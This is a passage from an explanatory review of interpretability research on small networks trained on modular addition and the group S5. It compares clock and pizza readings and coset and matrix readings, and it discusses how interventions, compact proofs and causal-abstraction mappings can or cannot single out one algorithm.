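This is the formula for the accompanying pizzas of Zhong and colleagues, which help most where the main pizza is weakest.

This one correction can account for both percentages, according to a calculation that isn't in the paper. If the correction is 37% as strong as the main term, the clock formula should explain about 98% of the variance and the pizza formula about 86%. The factor that depends on a−b then stays between 0.37 and 0.71, whereas in a pure pizza algorithm it ranges from nearly 0 to 1.

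The pizza formula had explained over 99% of the variance in Model A, but only for isolated circles, and isolating a circle removes the accompanying circle and its correction. The correction was also weak in Model A as a whole. Zhong and colleagues conjectured that weight decay makes the accompanying circles fade. If so, the light weight decay of 0.01 that Yip and colleagues used may have kept those circles strong.

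So a close fit to the clock formula doesn't even rule out a network whose attention layer only averages the two inputs.

### What the interventions can separate

Stander and colleagues tested the coset reading by changing parts of their networks. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the exact coset reading can't be true of these networks.

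| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of one side | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 0 and spread 1 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Add noise with mean 1 and spread 1 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 and spread 1 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

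Each main effect went in the same direction as in the S5 networks, but the sizes differ, partly because these networks trained for less time and began with a higher loss. Addition doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, yet swapping the embeddings still ruined the network because training had given the two sides different weights. The failure of the swap in S5 is therefore not evidence that one side stores right cosets and the other left cosets.

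A looser version of the coset reading could hold if these networks track the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues describe. But the interventions couldn't distinguish that version from its rivals, because they test whether the two sides must cancel and whether zero acts as a threshold, and a network can have both properties without exact cosets.

Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions and proofs have opposite strengths. An intervention that contradicts a reading's prediction is strong evidence against the reading, but a successful prediction is weaker support because other readings may predict the same result. A proof that gives a tight bound strongly supports a reading, but a poor bound may only mean that the proof was clumsy. They add that interventions don't measure how simple an explanation is. For example, a complete list of a network's weights would correctly predict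 the result of every intervention without explaining how the network works.

Interventions can be more demanding than the ones in the table. Wu and colleagues replaced the weights of their well-understood S5 networks with the idealised versions, and the loss fell in every case. This tests the exact values their formulas give, including the link between a neuron's input and output weights. But the idealised weights are also constant on cosets, so the result is stronger evidence against an incomplete coset reading than against coset readings in general.

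### An informal test of matrices against cosets

The 2026 post about two groups of 104 elements reports a different kind of test. The two groups have the same characters, so characters can't explain any difference between the trained networks.

The author first tried the method on addition modulo 113 and found that the embedding's weight was concentrated in a few irreps, as earlier researchers had reported. Three irreps held 94% of the weight, and removing any one of them greatly increased the loss.

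The post tested for coset information with a simple classifier that predicts the answer's coset from a network's activations. It often reached 100% accuracy, but a comparison classifier that used only the network's four or five strongest irreps did at least as well on average, so the post found no clear sign of coset information beyond those irreps. Networks without attention showed no clear sign of it either, though the result for one of the groups was close to the threshold.

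The full matrices explained more of the variance in the logits than the characters did, by an average of 6.3% for the dihedral group and 3.8% for the dicyclic group across 105 matched pairs of networks. This difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the author had predicted a larger gap for the dicyclic group and couldn't explain the result.

The extra variance isn't evidence of matrix multiplication. In the S3 example from the previous section, no neuron multiplies matrices, but the full matrix still explains more variance than the character does because the logits weight two of its diagonal entries unequally.

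Both measurements detect only what information is present, not what the network uses. The author considered deleting the matrix information that cosets can't express, but the coset information filled all 64 dimensions of the network's internal vectors, so there was nothing separate to delete. A network four times as wide would have room for this test. As it stands, the work is a small, informal replication of the finding that networks concentrate on a few irreps, and it gives little reason to prefer either reading of how the networks use them.

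### Why a tight bound doesn't single out one reading

The verifier of Wu and colleagues saves most of its time through bi-equivariance, a symmetry that many possible networks share. The squaring network that Morwani and colleagues built to multiply matrices also has it, so a verifier could check an ideal network of that kind on a single input pair, just as it does for a network that compares positions. The symmetry alone therefore can't show which of the two methods a trained network uses. The evidence for comparing positions comes from the other half of the proof, which requires the real weights to be close to the idealised ones.

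Two researchers could still describe the same idealised weights differently, one as vectors that an irrep permutes and the other as particular values on cosets. If both supply the same numbers to the same verifier, they get the same bound in the same time.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation, whatever method produced it. Such proofs can distinguish between two explanations that lead to different idealised networks or to checks of different lengths, but they support both equally if the explanations lead to the same check.

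## How far the weights decide between readings

A trained network's weights determine everything it computes. Anyone who downloads Zhong and colleagues' Model B can calculate the same logits for all 3,481 input pairs and the same output for every neuron. Researchers disagree about which description of those numbers to call the network's algorithm. The answer depends on when two algorithms count as the same, and researchers have used different standards for that, usually without stating them.

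### Four standards of sameness

Two networks could count as running the same algorithm if they share:

- their answers to every input pair;
- their logits, apart from a constant and an overall scale;
- the geometry of their intermediate values, meaning the shape that the input pairs form in a hidden layer;
- the formula for each neuron, with settings such as the frequency left free.

The table shows how many algorithms each standard finds in the two disputes.

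| What the networks must share | Clock and pizza | Multiplying matrices and tracking cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | One | One |
| Logits | Two, because only the pizza has weak pairs | One, for ideal networks that use the standard irrep of S5 |
| Geometry of the pre-activations | One, for the two kinds of transformer | Depends on how many directions *a* the neurons use |
| Formula for each neuron | One if the two phases can vary freely, two if not | Two |

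Nobody in either dispute argues that two networks run the same algorithm just because they give the same answers. By that standard, a lookup table would run the same algorithm as every accurate network.

Zhong and colleagues use the logits when they define a pizza by its output pattern. The clock and pizza formulas overlap so much that a good fit to one does little to rule out the other. For a cleaner check, Sager and colleagues fitted the clock's patterns to their networks' logits, then added the pizza's patterns and measured how much more of the variance the two together explained. The gain was at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial logits that followed the pizza formula exactly and 0.001 for random noise, so their networks showed no detectable trace of the pizza.

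Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use geometry to examine whether clocks and pizzas refute the universality hypothesis. They argue that if small networks can learn unrelated circuits for one task, a large language model may contain many unrelated circuits for a single task, which could make it hopelessly complicated to interpret. To cover all four of their architectures, they also count linear projections of the torus as the same kind of shape.

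This last step makes the standard very permissive. A network that ignored b couldn't add, but it would still meet the standard, because it would place its inputs on a single circle, which is also a linear projection of the torus. The finding that both kinds of transformer mostly form discs is more specific and more informative.

Geometry can also distinguish between some group networks, according to a calculation that isn't in the papers. In the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, all the neurons of an irrep share one direction *a*, so for the standard irrep of S5 their pre-activations vary in only 8 dimensions, 4 for each input. A network that multiplies the full 4 × 4 matrices needs 16 dimensions for each input, or 32 in total, but so does a network that tracks cosets with four independent directions. Counting dimensions can therefore rule out a full matrix product but can't confirm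 one.

The clearest way to separate the coset account from the matrix account is by the formula for each neuron, because an arbitrary combination of matrix entries isn't constant on cosets. Comparing formulas gives no firm answer in modular addition, where the clock and pizza patterns can both come from simple neurons. Whether the two patterns share a formula depends on whether equal phases count as part of the formula or as one setting among many.

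The dispute over modular addition is therefore largely about the standard for saying that two networks use the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues can be right that the logits follow two patterns while the McGill group is right that the first layers have one shape. Two factual questions remain: how much trainable attention multiplies the inputs, and whether that explains why Model B has no weak pairs.

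In the dispute over groups, Chughtai and colleagues made the more definite factual claim that the hidden layer multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b). Other researchers could check this by working out what the neurons compute. Wu and colleagues' circuit fits about half of the S5 networks they trained. In those networks, the claim is false for every irrep except the sign irrep, unless "multiply" means only that the final scores follow a matrix formula. The claim is unproven for the other networks.

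### Where the evidence comes from

The evidence in both disputes comes from four sources.

| Source | Clock and pizza | Representations and cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Nanda and colleagues: ten wave patterns reproduce the map from neurons to logits. Yip and colleagues: output phases are twice the input phases. | Stander and colleagues: most neurons' weights are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues: the output matrix is a multiple of the product of the two input matrices. |
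| Weights evaluated on all inputs | Zhong and colleagues: the correct logit depends on a−b in Model A but hardly in Model B. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues: both models form discs. | Chughtai and colleagues: two characters explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. |
| Interventions | Zhong and colleagues: with one circle left, Model A fails on the pairs that the pizza makes weak. | Stander and colleagues: reversing the sign of one side ruins the network, but reversing both doesn't. Wu and colleagues: idealised weights lower the loss. |
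| Comparison of many trained networks | Zhong and colleagues: pizzas give way to clocks as the attention rate rises. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues: the two kinds of transformer are the most similar pair of four. | Chughtai and colleagues: the irreps vary from run to run. Wu and colleagues: 55 of 100 S5 networks fit the full description. |

In a network with one-hot inputs and no attention, reading the weights is nearly the same as running the network, because each neuron has one weight for every possible left input and one for every possible right input. S5 has 120 elements, so 240 weights determine a neuron's pre-activation on all 14,400 input pairs. Stander and colleagues could therefore test each neuron against every subgroup directly from its weights.

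The two sources separate at the ReLU. It acts on the sum of a left and a right weight, so researchers have to work out its output for each pair of inputs unless a compact proof supplies a shortcut. With trainable attention, the sources separate earlier because the attention weights depend on both inputs. Researchers have to run Model B to find out whether it multiplies a by b, because no column of its weights shows this.

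Comparisons of many networks show what training tends to produce, but two populations can be very similar on average while individual networks in them differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' statistics therefore can't replace a close examination of Model B.

### Counting the readings of one tiny network

Researchers have proposed two or three readings of each of these networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took a network small enough to search thoroughly and counted how many readings passed the tests that interpretability researchers normally use. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is also addition modulo 2, the smallest case of modular addition.

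They searched in two directions. In one, they started with parts of the network. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept the 85 subnetworks, or *circuits*, that still gave every right answer. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. The circuits averaged 535.8 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

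In the other direction, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tested each candidate with an *interchange intervention*, which copies the chosen neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on a second input, then checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would if the corresponding value were copied. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

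Some of this abundance comes from the labels. Suppose a neuron outputs the number of inputs that are 1, which can be 0, 1 or 2. If values above 0.5 count as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If only values above 1.5 count, it is an AND gate. Both labels are consistent, but both leave out that the neuron counts. The formulas of Wu and colleagues predict the numerical value of each weight, so there is no cut-off to choose. The test for a circuit is also lenient, because it checks only the answers.

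Larger networks had more readings. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. The numbers fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, up to four, which suggests that a network with more to compute has less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, a section near the output with only three neurons per layer contained 3,209 working circuits.

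Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way. By that definition, the clock and pizza accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one side sorts networks by their outputs and the other by the shape of a hidden layer. The representation account of Chughtai and colleagues does conflict with the coset account of Stander and colleagues, because both describe what the same kind of hidden layer does to its two inputs.

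Thorough interventions can also reveal real differences between networks with identical answers. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 recurrent networks that tracked with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. For each network, it tested every set of hidden units to find the smallest one whose activations carried this information from one input to another in more than 90% of cases. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

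### When researchers can choose any mapping

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations before swapping them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, with the objects either matching in both pairs or differing in both. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers had found no set of neurons for either check, but they found both checks after rotating the space of activations. Geiger and colleagues therefore define whether a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted transformations.

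Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens if the class has no limits beyond invertibility. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
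- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The mapping can succeed because each hidden state identifies its input. The mapping can therefore compute what the algorithm would do with that input and produce a state that makes the network output the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

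Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. With a flexible enough mapping, interchange interventions worked perfectly even in models with random, untrained weights.

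The pizza algorithm shows that such mappings can do part of the network's computation themselves. The midpoint of two inputs lies at half the angle of the answer. A transformation could double the angle of every point and record separately which side of the disc it came from, so that no information is lost. Model A's first layer would then contain the clock's circle, and the network would pass as a clock. But the network itself doubles the angle only in the ReLU layer that follows.

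### Limits on mappings and a preference for short descriptions

The most common reply is to allow only linear transformations, which can't turn the pizza's disc into the clock's circle. Sutter and colleagues found that linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained language model, and that their success roughly followed the model's accuracy during training. They find the restriction to linear mappings intuitively appealing but say they can't justify it formally. Some features of networks may also not be linear.

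The limit also doesn't remove every false match. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings link causally unrelated features and so imitate a variable that the algorithm needs. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More restricted mappings, which only rotate the activations, failed on tasks that needed more flexibility.

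Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that raises a question similar to whether a group network multiplies matrices. The circuit receives four inputs. One part checks whether the first two match, and another computes the final answer directly from all four. No part checks whether the last two match, but comparing the results of the two existing parts reveals whether they do. Under a broad enough class of transformations, the circuit therefore implements an algorithm with a step that none of its parts carries out. Geiger and colleagues think the best way to settle such questions is to ask which description helps to predict and generalise.

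One way to check whether a mapping has only memorised how to imitate an algorithm is to test it on new cases. Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another set. A mapping that had only memorised should fail in this way, although some of their mappings did work on new examples made from familiar names.

A preference for short descriptions would also exclude Sutter and colleagues' mappings, which are themselves large networks. It favours the account of Wu and colleagues over its predecessors, by a rough count that isn't in their paper. A full circuit for the standard irrep of S5 has 25 neurons with 360 weights each, or 9,000 numbers. The coset reading needs about 12 numbers per neuron (five left values, five right values and two output values), or 300 in total. The ρ-set formulas need the four coordinates of *a* and a scale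 for the output. This count assumes the reader already knows the irreps of S5. Writing out the matrices would make the description longer, so the comparison depends on what mathematics one takes for granted.

Choosing the shortest explanation doesn't always leave a single reading. Méloux and colleagues object that it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation only because it uses one more neuron. Researchers also define the smallest circuit in different ways, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four forms of minimality.

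*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a simple case where the preference fails. Two nodes each copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. A circuit with only one of the nodes, left or right, gives every right answer. These two circuits are equally small, and both are incomplete. Switching off the left node has no effect on the full network's output, because the right node still passes on the signal, but the circuit with only the left node can no longer turn the output on. Only the circuit with both nodes correctly predicts the result of every such intervention.

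Some researchers may not need a unique reading. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. That standard works for two descriptions of the same idealised weights, but less well for clocks and pizzas, because the two formulas make different predictions about which pairs will be difficult for a network.

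### From small networks to large ones

Researchers can't run every input through a large network or test every set of its components. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in the smallest version of GPT-2, using 2,048 pairs of prompts. That model has 144 heads, so a complete search would cover 2¹⁴⁴ subsets.

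Without complete searches, the result depends more on how researchers sample and measure. When researchers varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), they got different circuits that weren't functionally interchangeable. Duplicate pathways like the two copying nodes also occur in large models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work that found several interchangeable pathways writing the answer at the same time in Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta.

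The right mathematics for a task may also be unknown. Researchers who studied modular addition already had the Fourier transform, and those who studied permutations had irreps and cosets. Multiplication modulo p shows how much the choice of mathematics matters. *The Discrete-Log Clock* recounts that earlier researchers analysed networks trained on multiplication with the waves that suit addition, and reported that the networks used all frequencies, with no clear sparse structure.

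Multiplication needs a different order of the numbers. With p = 7, the successive powers of 3 have remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If these are given positions 0 to 5, multiplying two numbers means adding their positions modulo 6. For example, 2 and 6 are at positions 2 and 3, which add to 5. The number at position 5 is 5, which is the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. A smooth wave in this order looks irregular in the usual one, so a researcher who didn't know the order could easily conclude that the network had no simple algorithm.

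Nobody has comparable mathematics for most of what a language model does, but arithmetic is an exception. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the model uses the same compact circuitry for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. In this case, researchers had an idea of what to look for from studying the small networks.

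Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without proposing a candidate for it. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour under study, then check whether a network's hidden representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If the two networks can't be told apart this way, they count as running the same algorithm. This is a version of the geometric standard, with similarity measured by linear transformations.

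They first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and 0.01 to the counting ones. The method can therefore show that two algorithms are partly similar, instead of only classing them as the same or different.

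Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Average similarity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. They couldn't explain why two of the Pythia models resembled particular GPT-2 models more closely than the rest did. To decide which components they could safely alter when making the variants, they relied on circuits that other researchers had already found.
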